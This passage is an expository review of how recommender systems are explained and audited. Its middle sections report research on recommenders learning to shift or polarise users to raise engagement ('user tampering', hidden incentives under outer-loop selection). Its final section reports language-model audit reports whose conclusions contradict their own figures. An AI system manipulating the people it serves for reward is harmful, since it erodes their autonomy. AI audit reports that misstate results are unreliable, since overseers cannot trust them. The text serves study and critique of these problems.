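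The methods also gave conflicting results for a change in training. Raising the cap on correction ratios during training from 0.5 to 10 lowered the importance-sampling estimate from 1.47 to 1.16 but left the doubly robust estimate at 0.63. An engineer could conclude that the change did serious damage or none at all, depending on the method, and the team had no live test to decide between the two estimates.

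### Splitting, imitating and simulating a policy

Splitting a policy's values by type of reward can make them easier to read. If the reward is a sum, the value of an action under a fixed policy is a sum too, so a model can learn each part separately. With VK's reward, track A might be worth 0.60 (0.25 from likes and 0.35 from listening) and track B 0.55 (0.45 from likes and 0.10 from listening). An engineer could then see that A ranks first because of its value from listening, even though B has a higher value from likes. The split would not show when those rewards arrive or whether the forecasts are right.

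The method doesn't apply directly to OneRec's P-Score, because the score is a network's output, not a sum of separate rewards. SlateQ offers some evidence that a decomposed value can be used to run a large feed, but it splits the value of a page by item. In simulations with 1,140 possible pages, SlateQ did 6.3 per cent better than random recommendations, while a method that learned one value per page did 2.2 per cent better and took about six times as long to train. These results show that splitting the value can help learning, but not that engineers given the parts would explain recommendations more accurately.

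A *surrogate policy* is a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, trained to imitate the original. People can read the rules, but even small errors add up over a session. If the surrogate matches 95 per cent of the original's choices, and the errors are independent, it matches all of the first 20 choices only 36 per cent of the time. After a mismatch, the two policies may also have different histories as input.

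YouTube's estimate of its older recommenders is an imitation of this sort, but it was built to correct the training data, and it is a neural network that nobody can read. The VK experiment suggests how hard imitation can be. A transformer trained to predict which track the existing recommender had chosen included the right one in its top 100, out of about 500,000, 32 per cent of the time. This test is demanding, and a surrogate that predicted only the genre would do better. But a short list of rules is unlikely to reproduce individual choices that a transformer gets wrong.

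Simulators produce possible futures that people can inspect. For the cooking course, an engineer could start a hundred simulated sessions with the first lesson and a hundred with the match highlights, then read what happened in each. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that realistic simulation of recommendation data was not viable. Ie and colleagues used invented users to compare algorithms, and found that planning ahead still beat short-sighted recommendation when these users chose items by a different rule from the one SlateQ assumed. This experiment tested the method's robustness, but did not test whether it correctly predicts a real person's future.

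VK's model of listeners is closer to what an engineer would need, because it learned from real histories. Listeners liked only 1.13 per cent of tracks. On a standard measure of how well a model picks out rare events, VK's model scored 0.24 at predicting these likes, compared with about 0.01 for random guessing. The team also used the model to improve recommendations by simulating several possible sessions and choosing the first track of the best one. The more sessions they simulated, the higher the predicted return. As the team acknowledges, this is not independent evidence that real listeners would be happier, because they used the same model to choose the sessions and to score them.

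A simulator trained on logs is also likely to be least accurate for recommendations that rarely appear in the logs, which are those an engineer most needs help with. For the cooking course, a more reliable test would be a live experiment in which the platform shows X or Y at random to similar users and counts their later clicks. This would test whether the averages of 0.5 and 0.9 are right, but not whether a particular user would have come back for the second lesson.

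## Detecting whether a recommender changes its users

A recommender trained to predict clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict, and a click log can look the same in both cases. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that designers usually want only better predictions and would often regard changing the users as cheating.

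### Learning a taste or creating one

An *induced preference shift* is a change in a user's preferences caused by the system's recommendations. With a different feed, the change would have been smaller or would not have happened. From outside, it can look the same as the system discovering a taste the user already had, or the user changing for ordinary reasons such as age, friends or boredom.

| What happened | Someone who now loves jazz | Someone who now believes the moon landings were faked |
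|---|---|---|
| Existing taste | She always loved jazz, and the app took months to find out | He already believed it when he joined |
| Ordinary change | A friend took her to concerts | A relative persuaded him |
| Induced shift | The app kept playing jazz and it grew on her | The app kept showing him videos about it and they convinced him |
| Induced shift that training rewarded | The same, and training had favoured jazz because its fans listen for longer | The same, and training had favoured the videos because believers watch more |

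*Manipulation* requires what the last row describes, and also that the change came about in a way the user would not endorse. This second condition is hard to apply because the jazz fan and the believer, who thinks the videos showed him the truth, are both glad of the change. Asking them beforehand wouldn't separate the two cases either, because the jazz fan might have turned down six months of jazz. The difference is that the videos misled the believer, and someone has to check them against the evidence about the moon landings to establish that. Measurements of users can show at most that a shift was induced.

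A measure of preferences may also fail to detect a change in belief. A measure based on viewing would record that the believer now chooses moon-landing videos, but it would record the same choice for someone who watches in order to debunk them.

### The argument that changing users pays

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can learn to change people's preferences and opinions in order to increase engagement. They call this *user tampering*. Their argument has five premises:

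1. The reward depends on what users visibly do, such as clicking.
2. Training aims at reward over many steps, so the state has to include how the user responded to recent recommendations.
3. Those responses depend on preferences and opinions that the system can't observe.
4. Recommendations change these preferences and opinions.
5. Some preferences and opinions lead to more engagement than others.

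A policy can therefore raise its return by moving users towards the preferences that yield the most reward, and a capable enough learner could find such a policy.

The third premise rests on an example. Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their recorded states are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so something outside the record must explain the difference.

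The first two premises describe design choices, and most commercial recommenders satisfy at least the first. The fourth and fifth are claims about people, and their strength will vary from subject to subject. Evans and Kasirzadeh suggest a harmless-sounding case in which a singer's fans comment a lot, so a system gains by turning other users into fans. The return is the same whether the comments come from these converts or from people who were always fans. Similarly, the later clicks that favoured the cooking course over the match highlights could have come from people who already wanted to cook or from people won over by the first lesson.

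The conclusion is only that tampering *can* be learned. Evans and Kasirzadeh separately say that a policy *exploits* tampering when it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Nobody can train a system on real people under that condition, so the definition can be tested directly only in a simulation.

### A simulated system that polarises its users

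In the simulation, a system recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. It counted how many articles it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked. There were five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on an article from the left-wing source and a 0.1 chance of clicking on an article from each of the other two.

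Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation included one way for the recommender to change users. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user raised that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1 to 10 per cent of its current value (5.5 per cent on average), up to a ceiling of 0.75. The same rule applied in reverse to right-wing users. The rule simplifies a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

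Polarising the strong-left user gets more clicks than showing only left-wing articles. Thirty left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Twelve right-wing articles get only 1.2 clicks, but at the average increase of a factor of 1.055 per article, they raise the chance of a left-wing click from 0.4 to the ceiling of 0.75, because 0.4 × 1.055^12 is about 0.76. The remaining 18 articles, all left-wing, then get 18 × 0.75 = 13.5 clicks, for a total of 14.7. A real policy gains less because it must first find out which side the user is on.

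The learner used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error the return from each action in each state. The discount was 0.999, so late clicks counted almost as much as early ones. Over 10,000 test sessions with each user, the policy for left-wing users had three phases:

- For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings.
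- For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these earned few clicks.
- For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles.

The policy did the reverse for right-wing users and did neither for the centrist, whose preferences no article could change. The same phases appeared with four users who were not included in training.

A much cruder policy got a similar number of clicks. It recommended the first ten articles at random and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Evans and Kasirzadeh find it worrying that repeated training runs consistently produced the harmful, polarising policy when a safer one was nearly as good. The similar click totals also suggest that a platform in this simulated world would have lost little by ruling out the harmful policy.

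### Incentives that reappear in short-sighted systems

One remedy is to train only for immediate reward, so that the learner gains nothing by changing users to increase later reward. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this is. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *hidden* if the learner would not learn that behaviour however capable it was, and *revealed* if it would. For example, if some kinds of user are hard to predict, a recommender has an incentive to drive them away, but this incentive stays hidden if training ignores which users come back.

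One of their tests was a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. An agent trained only on the current round should therefore defect every time, and agents given ordinary training did.

The researchers then added an *outer loop*, a second process that adjusts the first. It trained many agents in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from immediate reward, but the outer loop copied those that happened to cooperate because they scored better. Even without an outer loop, one short-sighted Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous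 one, so cooperation appeared to coincide with high rewards.

Another experiment simulated a news site. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. The recommender was a small network trained to predict clicks. In 20 trials, adding an outer loop over 20 such networks made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop caused larger changes when accuracy was above 60 per cent and smaller changes when it was below.

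Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that any benefit from changing users would go to a different learner. This brought cooperation in the game close to its normal level in most settings. It didn't work on the news site, and they concluded that other remedies were needed.

### Estimating the shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new recommender would change people before any of them use it:

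1. Collect logs of the lists that users saw and the items they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each user's current preferences from these logs and predict the next choice. This requires an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
3. Let the new recommender produce a list, let the model choose from it, add both to the history and repeat.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with a benchmark.

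They use two benchmarks, the user's initial preferences and what they call the *natural* shift, meaning how preferences would develop if the user saw random recommendations.

The comparison measures how much the chosen items would be worth under the preferences the user would otherwise have had. Suppose a user's preferences for cooking and football have become (0.5, 0.8), but would have become (0.8, 0.3) with a random feed. Match highlights, with the embedding (0.1, 0.9), are worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77 under the actual preferences and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35 under the random-feed preferences. The difference of 0.42 counts towards the size of the shift.

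The team tested the idea on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. These users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The team trained recommenders with and without a penalty for moving away from the two benchmarks, then added up the value of users' choices over each session. For this table, both training and scoring used the true preferences.

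| Recommender | Value to the user at the time | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty produced the most engagement, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' original preferences. Adding the penalty made the score positive but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. The resulting engagement was only 8 per cent lower than that of the short-sighted system without a penalty.

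Evans and Kasirzadeh make the stronger claim that a media recommender built only with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly not commercially viable, because a safe one would need a reward independent of engagement. However, Carroll and colleagues' penalised system greatly reduced the shift while still earning reward for engagement. Even so, a platform that already used reinforcement learning would be unlikely to give up 30 per cent of its engagement voluntarily, given that Kuaishou treats a 0.1 per cent change in viewing time as significant.

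A real company would also have to rely on the learned model of its users. The team trained its model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the scores of the worst one, which used reinforcement learning without a penalty. It estimated that recommender's scores in the last two columns as 1.28 and 2.05 instead of −0.08 and −1.09, so a company that rejected any recommender scoring below zero would have approved it.

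The choice of benchmark is also open to dispute. A random feed removes the policy's influence, but it still reflects what people upload. If a tenth of the videos on a platform are about faked moon landings, a user who is persuaded by them counts as having changed naturally. The penalty can also block welcome changes, including the jazz fan's. Krueger and colleagues often prefer giving a system no incentive to change preferences over giving it an incentive to preserve them, since people also change their minds because of good arguments. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will flag some harmless recommenders, and present it as a cautious first step.

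### Objections to the simulations

In all three experiments, the researchers programmed the simulated users so that recommendations could change them. Carroll and colleagues also made users more predictable when they held certain preferences, so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users. The experiments therefore show that a recommender can learn to change users if they can be changed, but they don't measure how easily real people change.

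Real people may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. If many people do this, recommenders will have less influence than in the simulations, and preferences will be harder to infer from choices because a user who ignores a video may not dislike it.

Another objection is that the reinforcement learners in real use don't look far enough ahead. YouTube's early policy added up rewards over four to ten hours, and OneRec may not plan ahead at all, whereas political opinions usually take longer to change. But the number of recommendations matters as well as the time, and thirty articles are less than a tenth of what an average user of a large short-video app sees in a day. The outer-loop experiments also suggest that a company that keeps whichever version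 did best in a live test of several weeks is selecting for effects that last weeks, even if it trained no version to produce such effects. This selection is probably much weaker than in the experiments, because companies compare fewer versions and less often.

A third objection is that reinforcement learning shouldn't be singled out, because ordinary supervised recommenders change users too. They create *feedback loops*, in which recommendations affect what people do and the resulting data shapes later recommendations. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction as reinforcement learning, but less strongly. An auditor who finds no reinforcement learning therefore can't conclude that users are unaffected. But training for long-term engagement favours preference changes that increase engagement, whereas a feedback loop can shift preferences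 in ways that don't benefit the platform.

### Why logs cannot settle the question

Suppose a music app played a listener 10 jazz tracks in January, of which she finished 24 per cent, and 100 in June, of which she finished 73 per cent. It looks as if she has come to love jazz. But perhaps she has always finished 80 per cent of bebop tracks and 10 per cent of smooth jazz:

- January: 2 bebop and 8 smooth tracks give 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.4 finished out of 10.
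- June: 90 bebop and 10 smooth tracks give 90 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1 = 73 finished out of 100.

In this version her taste never changed, and the app simply got better at choosing jazz for her. An analyst could detect this by sorting the tracks by style, but a large model may choose tracks by a pattern that has no name. Even if her taste did change, the analyst couldn't tell from the log whether it would have changed anyway, because the log records only what she did with the feed she got. This is the *identification problem*, in which the same data fits several causes.

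More data from the same system doesn't solve this problem. *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022) explains that feedback loops obscure cause and effect. Krauth developed a statistical correction for these loops and tested it in simulations, but it is meant to improve rating predictions. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different past recommenders will let a model predict the effects of a new one. That helps only if the past recommenders differed in relevant ways, for example if some played much more jazz than others to similar listeners.

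Records of what a platform recommends also cannot show what viewers came to believe, even when studies of those records agree. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes conflicting findings about YouTube. One study found filter bubbles, especially for right-leaning users, while Ledwich and Zaitsev found that recommendations among 800 political channels favoured mainstream and neutral content.

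An experiment can separate the causes, at least on average. The music app could randomly assign 1,000 listeners to its usual recommender and another 1,000 to a version that never increases the amount of jazz. After six months, it would play both groups the same 20 jazz tracks. Existing tastes and ordinary changes in taste should be about equal in the two groups, so if the first group finishes 45 per cent of the tracks and the second 30 per cent, the recommender caused an average shift of about 15 percentage points. However, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that studies of real users tend to be short and constrained by platform policies.

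### Evidence from real users

The clearest recent evidence concerns political opinions on X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users in the United States to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The experiment ran for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who were switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions than those who were not. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification and hostility between parties did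 not change detectably.

Because the experiment assigned the algorithm at random, it is good evidence of an induced shift in opinions, though not in preferences for content. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, but it also showed more entertainment and posts with far more likes. The experiment didn't test whether training had favoured conservative posts because they changed people, so it isn't evidence of manipulation.

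Switching the algorithm *off* had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm led newly switched users to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. People who already used the algorithm had probably followed such accounts earlier and kept following them. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so unmeasured differences between them may also contribute. Still, the result weakens a common test for influence, because if users don't change when a platform turns its recommender off, it may still have changed them long before.

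A second experiment shows how hard it is, even with random assignment, to tell whether a recommender has learned a user's taste or created it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform in which 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, and stopped for each user once that user had been shown one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

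During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75 per cent *more* at night than the second, even though only 18 per cent of them received a reminder. Eight weeks later, they were still using it 3.6 per cent more at night. Their feeds had also changed, with more videos about games, anime and sport and fewer about books and cars.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content. Because these people rarely saw any, the platform had little data showing that they liked it. The reminders produced the missing data, and the recommender adjusted. In their view, the recommender detected a taste that people already had.

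The lasting changes in the feeds support this explanation, because the extra boost had ended. But games gained a larger share than celebrity entertainment, which fits it less well. People who stayed up late during the campaign may also have formed a habit, which would be a change in the users. The researchers tried to separate the recommender's response from the users' by measuring what proportion of the recommended videos people played. That proportion rose in almost every category, but either better recommendations or a greater appetite for the videos would have raised it. Showing both groups the same set of videos after the campaign would have helped to distinguish these two causes.

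## Why graph neural networks are hard to explain

In most of the models described so far, other people's data affects only the training, and the live prediction uses the user's own history. A *graph neural network* also uses other people's data after training, whenever it computes a user's embedding. A test that deletes events from one person's history can therefore miss the most important cause of a recommendation.

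### Message passing

The simplest graph for a recommender has a node for each user, a node for each item, and a link wherever a user clicked an item. The network works by *message passing*. In each round, every node combines its neighbours' current embeddings into a new embedding of its own. After one round, a user's embedding reflects the items they clicked. After two, it also reflects the other users who clicked those items, and after three, the other items those users clicked.

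He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, describe a version simple enough to calculate by hand. Its rule for a user u is:

new embedding of u = sum over the items i that u clicked of (embedding of i) / (√n_u × √n_i)

Here n_u is the number of items the user clicked and n_i is the number of users who clicked the item. The rule for items is the same with the roles swapped. After the last round, the model averages each node's embeddings from all the rounds, including the initial learned one, and scores a user-item pair by the dot product of their averaged embeddings.

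Suppose Ana clicked a pasta video and a bread video, Ben clicked bread and pizza, and Cleo clicked pizza and pasta. Each embedding is a single number. Every user and every item has two clicks, so each neighbour's number is divided by √2 × √2 = 2, and each new number is half the sum of the two neighbours' numbers. If Ana's two videos start at 0.6 and 0.8, her number after one round is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.70.

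| Node | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cleo | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Pasta | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Bread | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Pizza | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Ana's score for the pizza video, which she hasn't seen, is 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.315. The next table shows the score after an engineer deletes one click and recalculates it with the same starting numbers.

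| Deleted click | Ana's score for pizza |
|---|---|
| None | 0.315 |
| Ana on pasta | 0.310 |
| Ana on bread | 0.270 |
| Ben on bread | 0.354 |
| Ben on pizza | 0.229 |
| Cleo on pizza | 0.308 |
| Cleo on pasta | 0.354 |

Ben's click on pizza matters more to Ana's score than either of her own clicks. Without it, pizza's average drops from 0.45 to 0.32. Ana's average rises from 0.70 to 0.72, even though her clicks haven't changed, because Ben's one remaining click now counts for more in the bread video's embedding. In a real system, retraining without Ben's click would also change the starting numbers.

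He and colleagues also derive a formula for how strongly one user, v, affects another, u, after two rounds. It multiplies 1/(√n_u × √n_v) by the sum of 1/n_i over the items both have clicked. Ben and Ana share only the bread video, so Ben's influence on Ana is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. His starting number of 0.6 contributes 0.15 of her 0.60 in round 2. If 10,000 people had clicked the bread video, his influence would be 0.00005.

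So a graph doesn't by itself make a model opaque. But even here, the formula doesn't predict the effect of a deletion. Deleting Ben's click on bread removes his 0.15 from Ana's round-2 number, yet her score for pizza goes up, because she is then the only person linked to the bread video and it has a larger weight in her embedding.

LightGCN has a readable formula because He and colleagues left out operations used in an earlier model, NGCF, which passed each message through trained weights and a nonlinear function. Removing these two steps made NGCF more accurate, and LightGCN, which also leaves out several other operations, was about 16 per cent more accurate than NGCF on average. The large production systems whose designs are public still use trained, nonlinear layers, so no such formula describes them.

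### How far influence spreads

If each node takes messages from 50 neighbours, one round reaches 50 nodes, a second reaches up to 50 × 50 = 2,500 more, and a third reaches up to 125,000 more, for a total of up to 127,550. The real number is usually lower because neighbourhoods overlap. Three rounds from Ana reach items, then users, then items, so her embedding can depend on up to 2,500 other people. The pizza video's embedding can depend on up to 125,050 people, because its three rounds reach users, then items, then users again. Most of these people are strangers to Ana, and her history contains none of their clicks.

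Collecting that many messages for every node is impractical on large platforms. Pinterest, where people save images called pins to collections called boards, solved this problem with a system called PinSage. Ying, He and colleagues (2018) report in *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems* that it ran on a graph of 3 billion pins and boards with 18 billion links. PinSage took short random walks from each pin, counted how often they visited other nodes, and used only the most visited nodes as neighbours, giving more weight to those with more visits. It ran two rounds of message passing. Live tests showed engagement gains of 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the setting.

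Its successor, OmniSage (Badrinath, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), is larger and harder to follow. It uses a graph of 5.6 billion nodes and 63.5 billion links. For each node, the system selects up to 75 boards and 75 pins, and a transformer combines their features. Every day it computes embeddings for more than 6 billion pins and boards, and other models use these embeddings as inputs. Across five uses, it raised the number of pins people saved by about 2.5 per cent. In an offline test of matching related pins and boards, the system found the right one 61 per cent of the time with the graph and 44 per cent without it, so much of its accuracy evidently comes from neighbouring nodes.

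Other platforms also compute graph embeddings in advance. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (2026) describes a friend recommender whose graph takes up 225 gigabytes. Adding its score to the existing ranking model raised two measures of new friendships by 16.0 and 11.5 per cent. Anyone investigating a suggestion there has to explain the ranking model, and then the precomputed score it uses.

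Meta's current system, described in *RankGraph-2* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), retrieves candidates for services with billions of users. It builds a new graph every three hours from the last 24 hours of activity. The graph links users to items, users to other users who engaged with the same items, and items to other items with the same audience. The full graph would have hundreds of trillions of links, so the system keeps only hundreds of billions. It then uses random walks to pick 50 important neighbours for each node, and combines a random sample of those neighbours in a single round.

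With one round instead of three, much of the difficulty of explaining the system lies in how it chooses neighbours. The random walks can cross many links, so Ana's 50 neighbours depend on the clicks of people who are not among them. An explanation that starts from those 50 leaves out how they were chosen, which strongly affects the results. In tests of predicting users' activity the next day, the system's top 100 included 48 per cent of the right items or users when neighbours came from random walks, and 26 per cent when they were picked at random.

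Meta keeps user-to-user links for only about 100 million nodes, which it selects by "business value". For everyone else, the system finds similar users by comparing embeddings from earlier training runs, so most users' neighbours may not be people who clicked the same things. If Ana is in this group, Ben is her neighbour because a previous version of the model gave them similar embeddings.

To find items, the system sorts users into 250,000 clusters, or an average of 4,000 people per cluster for every billion users. Each cluster has a queue of items that its active members have recently engaged with, and Ana's candidates include the latest items in her cluster's queue. A video can reach her because a stranger in her cluster liked it ten minutes ago. An engineer who repeats the request an hour later may find a different queue, even if the model and Ana's history haven't changed.

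### Reasons that reveal someone else's behaviour

A faithful explanation of Ana's pizza recommendation would be "Ben, who watched the same bread video as you, also watched this". Showing her that would also reveal what Ben watches, which he may never have agreed to.

Leaving out Ben's name does not always hide his identity. If Ana knows that Ben is the only other person who watched the bread video, the explanation "someone who watched this bread video also watched pizza" identifies him. LightGCN's formula makes the problem worse because it gives two users more influence on each other when they share items that few people have clicked. The strangers who most influence a user's recommendations are therefore often the easiest to identify. In friend recommendations, the link itself can be sensitive, for example if the app suggests a person because both users are in contact with the same therapist.

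A platform could show only reasons based on the behaviour of at least 100 people, such as "popular with people who watch baking videos". This protects Ben but leaves out the single click that mattered most. The platform could instead give the full explanation to an auditor bound to secrecy, but the person who received the recommendation still wouldn't know the reason.

### How GNNExplainer searches for a subgraph

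Even an auditor with full access couldn't read 127,550 nodes. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, therefore propose searching for a small part of the graph, a *subgraph*, that leads the trained model to the same prediction. They define a good subgraph as one with high *mutual information* with the prediction:

mutual information = H(Y) − H(Y given the subgraph)

Y is the model's prediction, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is fixed for a trained model, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction. If the model is given only the subgraph and predicts a 50 per cent chance of a click, the uncertainty is 1 bit, compared with 0.47 bits if it predicts 90 per cent.

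It is also 0.47 bits at 10 per cent, so low uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the prediction is still the same. To explain why a model made a particular prediction, Ying and colleagues use a version that looks for a high probability of that prediction. There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so the method learns a *mask*:

1. Give every link in the neighbourhood a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the link's messages by it.
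2. Run the model and record the probability of the original prediction.
3. Adjust the numbers to raise that probability, with a penalty for a large total and another for values that are neither close to 0 nor close to 1.
4. Repeat many times without changing the model itself.
5. Discard the links with low numbers. The rest are the explanation.

A second mask can select features of the nodes, such as a user's age or a video's length. To explain a predicted link, such as a user clicking an item, the method learns masks for both nodes.

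In the example with three users, the natural explanation for the pizza recommendation is the path from Ana to bread to Ben to pizza. Recalculating with only the three clicks on that path gives a score of 0.287, or 91 per cent of the original. But keeping only two of them, Ana's on bread and Ben's on pizza, gives 0.373, which is higher than the score from the whole graph. A search for the highest score would select these two clicks over the full path, although they don't connect Ana to pizza. It would also drop every click that lowered the score.

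The search can also give different answers on different runs. Suppose Cleo's starting number were the same as Ben's, and pasta's the same as bread's. The path through Cleo would then preserve Ana's score as well as the path through Ben. If the size penalty allows only one path, the random numbers at the start of the search can determine which one the engineer sees. In larger networks, the adjustments can also stop at a *local minimum*, a mask that no small change improves even though a very different mask would be better. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the local minima they reached were usually good explanations. Running the search several times and keeping only the links that appear every time would make the result less arbitrary, but it would remove both paths if each appeared in half the runs.

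### Removing links

A counterfactual explanation of a graph model identifies the links whose removal would change the prediction. For Ana, the most important single click is Ben's on pizza, because deleting it lowers her score by 27 per cent. The calculation has no random start, so it gives the same answer each time. But if the paths through Ben and Cleo can each support the recommendation alone, removing either may change little, as with the pasta and bread videos in a single history.

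Testing combinations of links would reveal this, but there are too many to test them all. If one run of the model takes a millisecond, removing each of 127,550 links in turn takes about two minutes, but removing every possible pair takes about three months. An engineer might instead use a mask to find a few dozen promising links, then remove those one at a time and in pairs.

For a recommender, both methods also have to account for competing items. A subgraph can preserve pizza's score but not its place in the list, and removing a link can also raise or lower other candidates' scores. Ben's click on pizza affects the embeddings of bread, Ana and everything else nearby. An engineer who wants to know why pizza came first has to recalculate the whole list after each removal.

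### Testing explainers on recommenders

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer mainly on artificial graphs in which they planted patterns. In one test they attached 80 five-node "house" shapes to a larger network and trained a model to recognise each node's position in a house. They counted an explanation as accurate if it picked out the links of the house. GNNExplainer was 17.1 per cent more accurate on average than methods based on gradients or attention.

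This shows that the method can find a known pattern, but there is no known pattern against which to check an explanation of Ana's interest in pizza. The test also assumes that the model relied on the whole house. If the model had learned to recognise the houses from some simpler clue, a faithful explanation would have scored badly. The other tests used molecules and Reddit discussions, not recommendations.

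*Explainable Graph Neural Network Recommenders; Challenges and Opportunities* (Mohammadi, 2023) reviews the obstacles to using such methods on recommenders. GNNExplainer has to run a new search for every prediction, which is impractical for a feed with millions of users. PGExplainer, a later method, avoids this by training a separate network to produce the masks. Mohammadi also warns that explanations of single predictions may be unreliable and that an attacker could alter the graph to produce a misleading explanation. For example, a seller on a social network might create accounts that click on the right items, so that a paid promotion appears to come from shared taste. The review is a plan for doctoral research and doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

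Graph models that use attention assign weights to links, but these weights raise the same doubts as attention weights in other models. Ying and colleagues add that a link has the same weight for every prediction, though it may matter for one and not for another. Li (2024), in *Towards Graph-based Explainable Recommender Systems*, also considers attention an unreliable source of explanations and proposes counterfactual reasoning instead.

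A useful test on a real recommender would be to run the explainer several times on each of a few thousand recommendations and record how often the runs agree. The next step would be a deletion test on the links it chose and on the same number of random links from the same neighbourhood. Without the random comparison, an explainer could score well just by choosing links close to the user, since almost any nearby link may matter more than a distant one.

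### Audit reports written by a language model

A subgraph of anonymous users is hard for most people to read, so *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Bias Analysis in Graph-Based Personalization Systems* (2026), by Ahire, Correia and colleagues, combines GNNExplainer with a language model that writes audit reports. The team used two samples of the Slovak social network Pokec, each with about 67,000 users. The *sensitive attribute* was region in one sample and gender in the other. They trained an ordinary graph network and two designed to be fairer, FairGNN and FairVGNN, then recommended to each user the ten most similar people that user wasn't yet connected to.

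The team applied GNNExplainer to one user from the region sample, chosen because the model's 99.8 per cent confidence made the explanation clear. Occupation fields in the profile had the most influence, and the region field had little. This is weak evidence that region didn't matter, because more than 95 per cent of the links in that sample join people from the same regional group. A graph network can therefore infer a person's region from their friends without using the region field.

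Five of the user's ten recommendations came from the user's own regional group. Ahire and colleagues see this as a partial improvement, since 95 per cent of existing links are within the same group. But about 66 per cent of users belong to one group and 34 per cent to the other. Ten random recommendations would therefore include, on average, six or seven from the user's own group if the user belonged to the larger one, and three or four if the user belonged to the smaller one, so five could be either less or more segregated than chance.

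The language model, Llama 3.2, wrote a report of about 100 words on each of the six combinations of model and sample. The heading says that GNNExplainer and Llama 3.2 generated the reports, but the published instructions gave Llama no subgraphs and no feature weights. They contained only four summary figures:

- the share of links within the same group before recommendation
- the same share afterwards
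- "bias amplification", where a negative value means that bias fell and a positive value that it rose
- "exposure disparity", a difference between the groups

The reports therefore can't explain why the system recommended anyone, and their conclusions about bias don't follow from the figures. Four of the six reports give the share of same-group links before and after, and the two numbers are identical in all four. All six values for bias amplification are positive, which means that bias rose according to the instructions, yet four reports conclude that the model reduced it. The values that can be traced to the paper's results are gaps between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Such a gap is never negative, so no model could have counted as reducing bias under the instructions.

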